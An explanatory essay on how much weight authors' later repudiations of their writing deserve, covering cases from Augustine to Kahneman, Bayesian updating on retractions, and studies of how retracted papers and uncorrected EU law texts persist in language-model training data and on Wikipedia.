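# How language models should weigh authors' later repudiations of their own writing

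## What does it mean for an author to disown a text, and how does the text reach a language model?

A repudiation is an author's public statement that they no longer stand by all or part of something they wrote. Scientists withdraw papers, for example, and philosophers and essayists change their minds in print. The original text usually stays in circulation, and many people now encounter it through language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large collections of text, which include disowned writing. How much the author's change of mind should count when a model answers a question depends first on what kind of change it was, and whether the model can take account of it depends on how the text reached the model.

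Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who has published online since he was young, disowns his early work unusually bluntly. On his homepage, he asks readers to treat anything "from 2001 or earlier" as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." The disowned writing includes *Sites* (1996), a post announcing two new web pages, one a guide to enhancing human intelligence and the other about the Singularity, the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. The second page offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He reasoned at the time that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably discover them. His later view is close to the reverse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critic's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,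 sums up one of his later posts as the view that "we're all virtually certain to die soon" because of advanced AI.

The notice is sweeping, because Yudkowsky disowns his early writing by date rather than by claim, and so also disowns whatever his younger self got right. It is also a little vague, because the date varies. On another page of the same site he calls "everything dated 2002 or earlier" obsolete, and elsewhere he has left 2002 and 2003 undecided, so an essay from 2002 is disowned on one page but not on another. He also did not mean the wording literally, though at least one human reader took it that way. In the comments under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on the forum LessWrong, someone attributed a piece from his early teens to "another person with the same name", then retracted the remark, having read him "overly literally".

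### Kinds of repudiation

A text's standing is its current status (endorsed, corrected, retracted or disowned), together with who gave it that status and when. In science, a journal can formally change a published paper's standing by issuing a retraction, a notice that withdraws the paper from the scientific record, with or without the authors' agreement. Retraction and repudiation overlap only in part, because an author may fight a retraction and still believe what the paper says.

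Journals also retract papers for different reasons. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, matched retracted papers against a public collection of scientific texts that developers use for training, and looked up the stated reasons in the Retraction Watch database. Of the 12,651 matches, 27% had notices that cited errors or unreliable results, and 22% had notices that cited rigged peer review or a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers). Copied or altered images came up in 17% of cases, plagiarism in 11%, publishing the same work twice in 10%, and made-up or falsified data in 7%. One notice can give several reasons. A result may be sound even if it was plagiarised or published twice, but fabrication removes the grounds for believing it.

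A correction, also called an erratum or corrigendum, officially changes part of a published text and leaves the rest in place. One of Gracia's examples is the French version of Directive 2002/15/EC, a European Union law on working time in road transport. The period for keeping records was first published as "at least one year" and later corrected to "at least two years". The corrigendum leaves the original publication as it was and gives the wording to read instead. The institutions that wrote the law also have the authority to fix its wording, so their correction settles which version applies.

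Nobody has that kind of authority over a disputed question in philosophy. In his preface to the *Philosophical Investigations*, dated January 1945, Ludwig Wittgenstein admitted to "grave mistakes" in his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, and thanked two critics, Frank Ramsey and Piero Sraffa, whose objections had led him to rethink it. He still wanted the old book available, because he thought readers could see his new ideas "in the right light" only against the background of the old ones. According to Hacker and Schulte (2009), who edited the fourth edition of the *Investigations*, he proposed in 1943 that Cambridge University Press print the new book together with the *Tractatus*. The press agreed, but by then he had moved on to another draft. Scholars still disagree about how much of the *Tractatus* he gave up. Stern (2004), in *From the Tractatus to the Investigations*,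 describes the conventional picture of two diametrically opposed Wittgensteins and finds none of the short answers given in encyclopedias satisfactory.

Some authors comment on their earlier writing book by book, which is far more useful to a reader than a cut-off year. Augustine of Hippo, the North African bishop, spent part of his last years reviewing his own books, ninety-three by his count. He could not call back the copies circulating around the Mediterranean, so in about 427 he published a guide to them, the *Retractationes*. Each entry typically gives the book's title, subject and opening line, followed by his comments. The word *Retractationes* means something closer to "revisions" than to "retractions". Augustine regretted having spoken too carelessly of "fortune" and having praised Plato too warmly, but he found no mistake of substance in his major theological works. One of the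 longest entries concerns *On Free Will*, an early work that his Pelagian opponents were quoting against him. He replied that he had never agreed with them and had only left out points that were not then at issue. A detailed list of corrections can also be advocacy, so an author's account of what has changed is worth checking against the books.

William Powell regretted *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a countercultural manual he wrote at nineteen, mainly on moral grounds. In a note to buyers on Amazon, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *William Powell, author of counterculture manifesto ‘The Anarchist Cookbook’, dies at 66* (2017), he called it "a misguided product of my adolescent anger" and rejected its central idea, that violence is an acceptable means to political change. Anderson's *‘Anarchist Cookbook’ Author Wants Book Pulled From Print* quotes a newspaper column in which Powell describes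 the premise as "profoundly flawed". When a film crew asked him late in life about attacks that people had linked to the book, he said he did not know what influence it had had on the attackers, but could not imagine that it was positive. These reasons concern what the book encouraged and what readers might do with it, not whether its factual statements are accurate.

Finally, some authors recant because someone forces them to. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition made Galileo renounce the view that the Earth moves. The wording of his repudiation was complete, but it is poor evidence of what he believed.

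### Three separate questions

Galileo argued in print that the Earth moves, which is true, and later swore that he rejected the idea. His case shows the difference between three questions that people easily confuse: what the author wrote, what the author thinks now, and whether the claim is true.

How much a repudiation matters to the answer depends on which of these questions a person is asking. If a historian asks a language model what Yudkowsky urged in 1996, the model should include the line about reaching the Singularity quickly, even though he later disowned it. If a reader asks what Yudkowsky thinks about AI now, the model should use his later work, because answering from the 1996 post would misrepresent a living person. If someone asks whether humanity should hurry towards superhuman AI, the fact that an early enthusiast changed his mind is one consideration, but the arguments that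 changed it matter more.

The questions sometimes have a single answer. For the corrected directive, what the institutions now endorse is also what the law requires, and only a legal historian would care about "one year". In philosophy and essays, the answers rarely agree. When the author is dead, as Wittgenstein and Powell are, what he thinks now can only mean the last view he put on record. Most authors never say whether they still agree with their old work, and their silence is weak evidence that they do, especially weak after thirty years.

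### How the text reaches a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers begin with a training corpus, the collection of texts from which the model learns, which typically includes a large part of the public web along with books and scientific papers. During training the model predicts each token in these texts from the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really did come next becomes slightly more probable. For a text made up of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training reduces is

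L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over every token in the text. The loss L is low when the model gives high probability to the words that are actually there.

The formula has no term for a text's truth or standing. If the corpus contains the uncorrected French directive, training rewards the model for predicting "one" after the words for "at least", even if every lawyer in France knows that the figure should be two. If the passage appears three times with "one" and once with "two", and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the copies, the loss is lowest when the model gives "one" a probability of three quarters. If earlier text does distinguish them, such as the word "corrigendum" at the top of the corrected copy, the model can learn to predict "two" after that word and "one" elsewhere. Developers later train the model on example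 answers and ratings of its replies to make it an assistant. This shapes how the model answers, but it does not mark which texts in the corpus their authors still endorse.

A disavowal is most likely to affect what a model learns about a text if the two appear together, and usually they do not. Yudkowsky's notice is on his homepage, apart from the essays. His licence for one of them, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), lets anyone copy it if they omit nothing, mark any additions and link to the original page. At least one other website has a copy. Terms like these preserve opinions that the author later drops, and a reader of the copy learns of the change of mind only if the copier adds a note or the reader searches for it. Yudkowsky did put a note near the top of *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) stating that "much of this document has become obsolete", and because the note is part of the document,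 the copy includes it.

Training further weakens the connection between an essay and a notice on a different page that disowns it. Developers generally cut the corpus into segments and shuffle them, so the two appear at unrelated points in training, and the model does not follow links between them. To connect them, the model would have to learn a rule from the notice about one author and a range of years, then apply it to essays whose text may not include a date.

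Gracia measured how often corrections to official texts fail to reach a training dataset. EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, holds EU acts as first published, and a check of 337,204 documents found no corrigendum. Of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing from the dataset, which still contained the erroneous passages. Gracia also confirmed that 124 corrected errors remained in copies on the web, 113 of them outside EU websites. Retracted papers also remain in training data. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for essays and works of philosophy, and it would be hard to make one because no register lists authors' changes of mind.

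Timing can also keep a model from learning that an author has disowned a text. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, the training corpus contains no texts. If an author disowns an essay after that date, a model trained on the essay cannot have learned from the disavowal. Even if the author disowns it earlier, the corpus may include the essay and miss the notice. Some authors want their old views withdrawn from AI training.

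### Answers with and without documents

A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from what it learned in training, without documents or web search. The parameters hold no list of sources, so neither the user nor the model can look up which version of a text the answer came from. In retrieval, documents are fetched when the question is asked and added to the context, which is all the text the model is given, including the question. This changes the earlier tokens on which every prediction depends, without changing the parameters, so a correction published yesterday can affect an answer today.

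Gracia tested both situations on the same 59 serious corrections to EU law. Without documents, five models gave neither version in 167 of 295 answers. When they did give one, it was the erroneous version 57 times out of 127, or 45%. For example, all five answered that a certain test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, as in the original text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. Gracia then put both passages in the context and asked which one applied. When nothing indicated which was the correction, the models picked the corrected passage 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When each passage had a date and a label identified the corrigendum, the four larger models picked the corrected passage 99–100% of the time.

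That last test was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer. The closed-book figure comes from a small set of questions, with no comparison set of passages that nobody had corrected, and a separate experiment failed to link the errors to the datasets Gracia had examined. Still, the passages were the same, so the gap between 53% and 99% came entirely from information about their standing. A search tool that fetches a copy of Yudkowsky's 1998 essay but not his homepage gives the model his old opinions without that information.

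## How much should an author's repudiation lower our confidence in the text?

An author's repudiation of a text is evidence about whether its claims are true. That evidence can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on how much more often authors disown false claims than true ones.

### Updating on a repudiation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let T mean that a claim is true, F that it is false, and R that its author has publicly disowned it. Then

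P(T | R) = P(R | T) P(T) / [P(R | T) P(T) + P(R | F) P(F)].

Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a claim before learning whether its author has disowned it (P(T) = 0.7), and authors of this kind disown 3% of their true claims (P(R | T) = 0.03) and 30% of their false ones (P(R | not T) = 0.3). Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 are true and 300 are false. The authors disown 21 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones, so only 21 of the 111 disowned claims are true, and a repudiation lowers the reader's confidence from 70% to about 19%. Of the 889 claims that aren't disowned, 679 are true, so the absence of a repudiation raises the reader's confidence to about 76%.

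The calculation is shorter in odds. The reader starts at 7 to 3 in favour of the claim. Authors are a tenth as likely to disown a true claim as a false one, so a repudiation changes the odds to 7 to 30, which is 19% again. When an author repudiates a claim, only the ratio of these two rates matters, so the reader would also end at 19% if authors disowned 3% of their false claims and 0.3% of their true ones.

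These rates are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. To measure them, a researcher would need to know which claims were true without relying on the authors' opinions. That is possible for some scientific findings, but hardly for philosophy.

The rule also applies claim by claim, which matters when an author disowns many claims at once. A blanket notice like Yudkowsky's is evidence that the early writing as a whole is unreliable, so a reader who knows nothing else about a sentence from 1998 should trust it somewhat less. Specific comments like Augustine's deserve more weight on the points they cover.

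### Recantation under pressure

Galileo's abjuration has almost no bearing on whether the view he abjured is true. In 1632 he published the *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, which argued for Copernicus's view that the Earth travels round the Sun. The Inquisition considered this view contrary to Scripture, tried him in Rome and threatened him with torture. On 22 June 1633 he swore an oath abjuring his errors. He could have been executed for refusing, so he had the same reason to swear whether or not the Earth moves, and the inquisitors would have demanded the oath in either case.

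Suppose such pressure leads authors to disown 50% of their false claims and 45% of their true ones. Out of the same 1,000 claims, they disown 150 false ones and 315 true ones, so a disowned claim is still about 68% likely to be true. If the two rates were equal, the probability would stay at 70%.

Most pressure is harder to see than the Inquisition's. An author may back down because of an employer, a lawsuit or a hostile public, and never mention it. Suppose that before hearing of any repudiation, a reader thinks the author is equally likely to be pressured or free. Averaging the two pairs of rates gives 40% for false claims and 24% for true ones, so a repudiation lowers the reader's confidence in the claim from 70% to 58%. This is closer to the result for pressured authors than for free ones, because pressured authors recant about four times as often, which makes the repudiation itself a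 sign of pressure.

### Is the later view the better one?

When nobody forced the change, it is natural to think that the later view should win, because the author has had longer to think. Philosophers have studied a close relative of this idea, which is whether a person should defer now to the opinions she expects to hold later. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that she should, and called the rule Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

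Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r,

where Cr₀(A) is the person's confidence in a claim A now and Cr₁(A) is her confidence in it at some later time. On the supposition that she will later be 20% confident of A, she should be 20% confident of it now. If she does not know what she will think, her present confidence should be the average of her possible later opinions, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

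Van Fraassen originally argued that someone who breaks the rule will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that each seem fair to her at the time but together lose her money whatever happens. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he stopped relying on this argument and used the example of a weather forecaster instead. The forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although by his own procedures any data that could come in overnight will bring the figure below 20% by morning. The evening forecast is plainly defective, even if nobody bets on it. Van Fraassen drew a weaker rule from this example: a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold.

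Deferring to a later self can be a mistake because later selves are not always better informed. Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample to Reflection. In one, from the philosopher David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident you can fly by flapping your arms. Under Reflection, you should already be 99% confident. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget it. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you will be 10% confident that you had it tonight. Lowering your confidence to 10% now would be unreasonable, because you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

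Briggs first restricts the rule to people who are certain that they will receive only true evidence and will respond to it correctly. Hardly anyone meets that condition, so Briggs also gives a version with a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Dᵣ is the amount by which you expect your later confidence, r, to exceed what your evidence will support. With the drug, Dᵣ is the whole gap between 99% and your present confidence, so learning that you will be 99% confident should not change your confidence now. In a milder case, a magician named Persi is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows the result and that otherwise he will guess, so you expect his report to be right 95% of the time. Dᵣ is then five percentage points, and supposing you will become certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of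 heads now.

A reader can make the same kind of correction for another person's change of mind. Galileo's oath is like the drug in that the same process would have produced it whatever the facts were, although the drug changes what people believe and the Inquisition probably changed only what Galileo was willing to swear. A persuasive colleague is more like Persi. Briggs also imagines an agnostic who expects to become 90% confident that God exists if she studies at a university where all the professors think people may choose their beliefs. Her expected conversion is a reason to believe if the university would teach her to notice real evidence, but not if it would only lower her standards. Readers face the same question about an essayist whose politics changed along with his friends, and they can seldom answer it without seeing his reasons.

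Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, argues that a belief gains no credibility from being one's own, though reflection suggests otherwise. He imagines meeting a professional fish scientist at a party while carrying a "belief-downloader". The device scans both people's brains, finds one claim about fish on which they disagree, and replaces his belief with hers. He has no reason to suspect any particular one of his beliefs, but she knows more than he does, so using the device is reasonable. It would be unreasonable with someone who knows less. With someone equally well informed, Christensen thinks it makes no difference whether he uses it. If a belief gained any credibility just from already being his, he would have a reason to refuse, and he finds none. He concludes that a belief is worth keeping because of the learning behind it, whoever did the learning,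 and calls this principle Epistemic Impartiality.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that a person's opinions are not generally required to fit together over time, but argue that they are in particular cases. Spohn (2023) defends a counterpart to van Fraassen's principle that concerns past opinions instead of future ones. These disputes are about how a person should treat her own opinions.

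A reader can more easily be impartial between an author's earlier and later views, since neither is the reader's own. The betting argument has little force between people. A bookmaker can also take money from a group whose members disagree, as Easwaran and Stern point out, following Christensen, yet people are not generally required to share each other's opinions. It still matters who knew more. The later author usually did, having normally read the earlier text and seen what happened afterwards. But an author at seventy may have forgotten evidence he had at forty. The reader may also know something the author never learned, such as the result of an experiment done after the author's death, and should weigh that alongside the author's last opinion.

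*Deference, respect and intensionality*, a paper on extending Reflection to other people, argues that whether one ought to defer to a person at a time can depend on how one identifies the person and the time. For example, a reader might sensibly defer to "the author after he had read his critics" but not to "the author in the year he was ill" if the reader doesn't know that both descriptions fit the same man in the same year.

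### What a reader can check without the author

An author's reliability matters to the extent that readers have to take the author's word for something. Readers of an experimental report have to trust that the researchers ran the study as described and left out nothing important. But a competent reader can check each step of a proof, so it makes no difference whether its author is honest or still believes it.

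Researchers sometimes admit that their testimony was incomplete. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to write statements about their own published findings that they no longer trusted. Each study had to report a new empirical finding, and the author had to have lost confidence in its main result, mostly because of problems with the theory or methods. The author also had to take responsibility for the errors, so the organisers turned away people who had lost confidence only because other researchers could not repeat the result. They collected thirteen statements, each about a different study.

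Seven of the statements described p-hacking, which means making analysis choices, such as which comparisons to run or report, that favour a statistically significant result. The authors had not necessarily meant to mislead anyone. Stefan Schmukle, for example, had two versions of a test of people's unconscious gender self-image and two ways of measuring their fingers. Only one of the four combinations gave a significant correlation, and he reported only that one because he had persuaded himself it was the best. Simine Vazire wrote that she ran many more analyses than she reported and picked the results that fitted her story.

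Readers of the original articles could hardly have discovered any of this. Rohrer and colleagues therefore argue that authors have no special authority over what their data mean but do have special access to how the data were produced, so readers should revise their opinion when an author discloses something new about that process. They add that a loss of confidence may deserve some weight even without a new disclosure. Authors tend to be biased in favour of their own work and rarely disown a true claim, so when one of them gives up on a finding, the case against it is probably strong.

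Authors may also have less information about their work when they repudiate it than they had when they wrote it. Richard Lucas, who lost confidence in a 2001 paper on what extraverts enjoy, could not remember how he and his coauthor had chosen their sample sizes. Jessica Witt could not recheck one of her experiments because the data had been lost.

Sharing a study's data makes readers less dependent on anyone's word. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine published their data and analysis code with a paper on testosterone and women's preferences for makeup. A colleague who wanted to use the material in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine looked into it, agreed that their main effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. Someone who had downloaded the files could have reached the same conclusion without hearing from Jones or DeBruine.

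### How often authors lose confidence and keep quiet

Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were not sure. The researchers asked those who had lost confidence about the case they felt most responsible for. The most common main reason, at 52%, was questionable research practices such as p-hacking and selective reporting. More than half (56%) attributed the loss of confidence to a mistake or lapse of judgement by the research team, and 28% took primary responsibility for it.

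People had made their loss of confidence public in only 17% of the cases, mostly in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that was not linked to the original article. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough to say anything, 46% thought it unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings. In addition, 25% had no suitable place to publish the news, and 24% feared how people would react.

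The sample was not representative. The organisers advertised the survey on mailing lists, in Facebook groups and on Twitter, and scientists with something to confess, or an interest in confessions, may have been more likely to respond. The percentages describe researchers and the cases they chose to report, not the share of all published findings that an author doubts. The survey also did not test which of the doubted findings were false, so it cannot supply the two rates that Bayes' rule needs.

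Still, it gives a good reason to treat silence as weak evidence. Suppose the 30% and 3% in the first example are the rates at which authors privately stop believing their false and true claims, and that they disclose only 17% of these losses of confidence, whether the claim is true or false. The public rates are then 5.1% and 0.51%. A repudiation still lowers the reader's confidence from 70% to 19%, because the ratio of the two rates is the same, but silence raises it only to 71%, compared with 76% before. If unsure authors are the ones who keep quiet, as the survey suggests, public repudiations may be stronger evidence against a claim than private doubts.

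### Arguments, proofs and claims that lose their support

Suppose a reader has worked through a proof and is 99% confident that it is sound. The author then disowns it without giving a reason, and the rates are 30% and 3% as before. The odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which leaves the reader 91% confident. Confidence falls by only 8 points because the reader had checked the proof, whereas the same repudiation brought the earlier claim down from 70% to 19%. The repudiation is still a reason to check again. If the author names the faulty step, the reader can look at it, and the author's reputation then hardly matters.

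Essays and works of philosophy usually fall between a proof and a laboratory report. Anyone can check whether the conclusion followed in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for hurrying towards the Singularity. It is harder to judge whether his assumption about what a superintelligence would discover was plausible. His later opinion on that is worth something because he has spent decades on the subject, but so are the opinions of people who have studied it for as long and disagree with him. Nobody appears to have measured whether philosophers' later views are more often right than their earlier ones, and doing so would seem to require settling the philosophical questions first.

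A repudiation can also remove the support for a claim without giving any reason to think it false. In 1992 the psychologist Christopher Chabris and a coauthor reported, from tests on sixteen chess masters, that the right half of the brain matters more than the left for recognising chess positions. He later disclosed that they had tried several rules for discarding unusual trials and kept an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. He concluded that the claims "may be true, but not because of our experiment."

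A reader who accepts this should go back to whatever he or she would have believed without the experiment. If the paper had raised the reader's confidence from 50% to 70%, the repudiation should lower it to 50%, not to 19%. Bayes' rule gives 19% if true claims are a tenth as likely as false ones to be disowned in this way, and 50% if they are three sevenths as likely. A summary can mislead a reader badly if it confuses "the author no longer stands by the study" with "the author now thinks the opposite."

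### Kahneman's partial repudiation

Daniel Kahneman gave a good example of a repudiation that separates what the author gives up from what he keeps. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes research on priming, in which a word or image that people barely notice influences what they do next. In 2012 another team reported that it could not reproduce a prominent study from the chapter. In 2017 Ulrich Schimmack, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan examined the chapter's sources in Replicability-Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*.

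Their analysis relied on statistical power, the chance that a study will find a significant effect if the effect exists. Retraction Watch's *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies* summarises the result. All 31 studies reported in the chapter's sources had significant results, although their median estimated power was only 57%. If each study had a 57% chance of success, all 31 would succeed about once in 37 million attempts. It is far more likely that other studies had failed and gone unpublished, or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. The critics subtracted the 43-point gap between the 100% success rate and the estimated power from the estimated power of 57 to get a score of 14, and they regarded any score under 50 as a warning sign.

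Kahneman (2017) replied in the comments on 14 February, accepting the blog's basic conclusions without endorsing its statistical method or judging the individual studies. He wrote that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". When he wrote the book, he had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed. He now saw that their agreement was suspicious, since small studies should sometimes fail even when the effect is real. He found this especially embarrassing because his first paper with Amos Tversky, in 1971, had warned against trusting small samples.

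In the same comment on Replicability-Index, he wrote that he still believed actions can be primed, sometimes by things people do not consciously notice, because there was adequate evidence for each of the psychological processes this would require. But he had changed his mind about the size of the effects, which "cannot be as large and as robust as my chapter suggested".

A reader can therefore treat the parts of the chapter differently. The argument from 31 successes out of 31 is easy to check, so the reader can give up the chapter's evidence without relying on Kahneman's authority. The claim that priming has large and reliable effects on behaviour loses its evidence and its best-known advocate. Kahneman still supports the claim that actions can be primed at all, and other people can test the reasons he gave. Several commenters did so under the post. The psychologist Jeff Bowers objected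 that subliminal priming lasts only seconds, and another commenter cited a 1997 paper in which the effect disappeared after fifteen seconds. A third answered that the same paper had found long-lasting effects in a different task. Kahneman's concession concerned only one chapter, so a language model would be wrong to answer that he retracted *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

### How far does doubt spread?

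When an author disowns a text, we may also need to decide how much to doubt work that others have already built on it. The best measurements concern formal retractions. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) took 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 that had not been retracted by the end of January 2024. He counted how many already retracted papers each one cited, fixed those counts, and then checked which of the 10.5 million papers were retracted between February 2024 and October 2026.

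| Retracted papers cited | Later retracted, all papers | Later retracted, reviews left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3–4 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Review articles account for the dip at the bottom of the middle column. They cite many papers, and journals almost never retract reviews. The highest figure, 2.27%, comes from only 10 retractions among 441 papers.

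Citing one retracted paper is thus associated with a later retraction rate nearly eight times as high. Some of the difference arises because some journals retract papers in batches and papers in the same journal often cite each other. When Mohasel Arjomandi compared papers from the same journal and year, those citing at least one retracted paper had about three times the odds of later retraction. Even this link may not be due to reliance on bad results, since papers from the same paper mill may cite one another. The link was strongest for papers that cited a retracted paper from a paper mill.

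Papers that cited one retracted paper were retracted at nearly eight times the baseline rate, but that was still only about 1 in 370. Of all the papers that journals retracted, 84% cited no retracted work. These figures cover less than three years, and journals miss many faulty papers, so the rates of actual error are surely higher. Still, the figures don't support distrusting everything that cites a disowned text. People also cite papers in passing or to criticise them, and a citation count doesn't show which papers really depend on the work they cite.

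A repudiation should lower confidence in a later paper's conclusion to the extent that the conclusion depends on the disowned claim. Suppose the conclusion is 80% likely to be true if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. A reader with 70% confidence in the claim should be 65% confident in the conclusion (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%). If a repudiation lowers confidence in the claim to 19%, confidence in the conclusion should fall to 39.5%. If the paper mentions the claim only in passing, so that its conclusion is 80% likely if the claim is true and 78% likely if it is false, the same repudiation should lower confidence in the conclusion only from 79% to 78%.

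Doubt can also spread to the author's other writing, and the stated reason for the repudiation is a better guide to how far than any citation. Julia Strand, another contributor to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, found that a faulty timer in her software had slowed the responses in one condition of an experiment and produced the effect she reported. This error has no bearing on her other papers unless they used the same program. But if an author admits to a habit, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, readers have reason to recheck other papers from the same years, even those the author has not mentioned.

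## Do language models know which papers have been retracted?

A retraction can affect a model's answer only if the model learned about it in training or finds it while answering. Retractions are a good test of whether models detect authors' repudiations, because journals announce retractions publicly and the Retraction Watch database records their dates and reasons. A model that misses retractions will probably also miss an essayist's change of mind, which no database records.

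### Retracted papers in training data

Gracia searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts from the Allen Institute for AI. It is the scientific part of Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens made for research on training language models. Gracia took 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022, all with unique titles of at least 30 characters, looked in peS2o for the same title and year, and found 12,651 matches. In a first check, only 25 of 30 matches were correct, which was below the standard Gracia had set in advance. In a larger check, 145 of 150 were correct. At that rate, peS2o contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers, or nearly one in three. In health and biology the share was 48%.

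For 115 of the 145 papers (79%), nothing in peS2o mentions the retraction. If that share holds for the whole collection, a model trained on it learns from about 9,700 retracted papers without any sign that journals withdrew them. Not all of these papers are wrong, since journals also retract papers for reasons such as duplicate publication. The 79% figure is based on readings by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and no person checked its readings of the retracted papers.

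As the first section described, 95.5% of the EU law corrections that Gracia could test were missing from a legal training dataset. Many of those corrections are minor, but in a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without the changes of scope, which are the most debatable, the number falls to 20.

Gracia also looked at Internet standards, which are published in numbered documents called RFCs. Their editor publishes lists of verified errors. For example, RFC 3390 has "larger" where it should have "smaller" in a description of how much data a connection may send at the start. Of 2,321 verified errors, Gracia found 60 (2.6%) uncorrected in a sample of FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages, on pages collected more than a month after the error was reported. The sample covers only about 1/150 of the English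 corpus, and most passages from technical standards probably have few copies on the web, so the low percentage doesn't show that the corrections spread. The corrected wording also appeared on a page collected after the report for only 2 of the 60 errors. The count falls from 60 to 2 if time is measured from the editor's last update to the entry instead of from the report.

All of these datasets are public. The companies behind the best-known chatbots mostly keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the count on that data and have to test the models instead.

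### How people cite retracted papers

A model could also learn of a retraction from papers that cite the retracted work, even without the official notice, but these papers seldom mention it. In a study of biomedical papers, *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) found that 722 of 13,252 passages citing a retracted paper (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. They counted only citations published after the calendar year of the retraction, to allow for articles already in press.

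Authors acknowledge retractions much more often when they cite notorious papers. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies, including one that examined citations of Andrew Wakefield's paper in the *Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal partly retracted the paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. The partial or full retraction was acknowledged in 38% of citations between 2005 and 2010, and in 72% between 2011 and 2018. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the figure was 47.5%. A model's training data is therefore more likely to mention a famous retraction than an obscure one, so a model has the best chance of recognizing retractions in tests that use famous papers.

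Many retracted papers still collect citations, although most collect few. In a random sample of 397, Gracia found that 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 in total. The share was somewhat higher in two narrower samples, at 76 of 120 papers (63%) in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023) and about 70% of 887 papers in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024). The citing authors could have found out about almost all of the retractions in Gracia's sample, because OpenAlex, the free index that Gracia used for the citations, marks 392 of the 397 papers as retracted.

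Publicity has mixed effects on citations of retracted papers. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted, and finds that the most cited retracted papers lose the most citations. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) compares citations before and after retraction, and finds that the average rose for papers with a lot of news or social media attention and did not change significantly for papers with none. Both results can be true, because a much-discussed paper can gain citations from one year to the next and still fall behind similar papers. According to research that Mohasel Arjomandi reviews, retracted papers also attract more online attention than comparable papers do, and retraction does little to reduce it.

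A retracted finding can also spread without a citation to the original paper. In one case study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, researchers followed 35 articles that had reported a retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Deleting the retracted paper from a training corpus could still leave that information in all 23.

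### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a standard part of training corpora, and its editors are slow to correct articles that cite retracted papers, although they can do so as soon as a paper is retracted. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, 20.1% afterwards without a warning, and 28.4% afterwards with one. About two in five of the citations added after the retraction therefore had no warning.

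The 71.6% of citations that needed repair went unrepaired for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only when someone removed it or put a visible warning in the body of the article. RetractionBot automatically flags retracted papers in the reference list, but these notices did not count as repairs because many readers never look there. The flags do seem to help, since editors repaired flagged citations sooner. Editors were slower to repair citations of highly cited papers, possibly because they hesitated to challenge a source that looked authoritative.

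By October 2024, people had viewed the affected articles more than 250 million times. The figure comes from a rougher method, searching articles for words such as "retract". Most readers will not have looked at the sentence in question.

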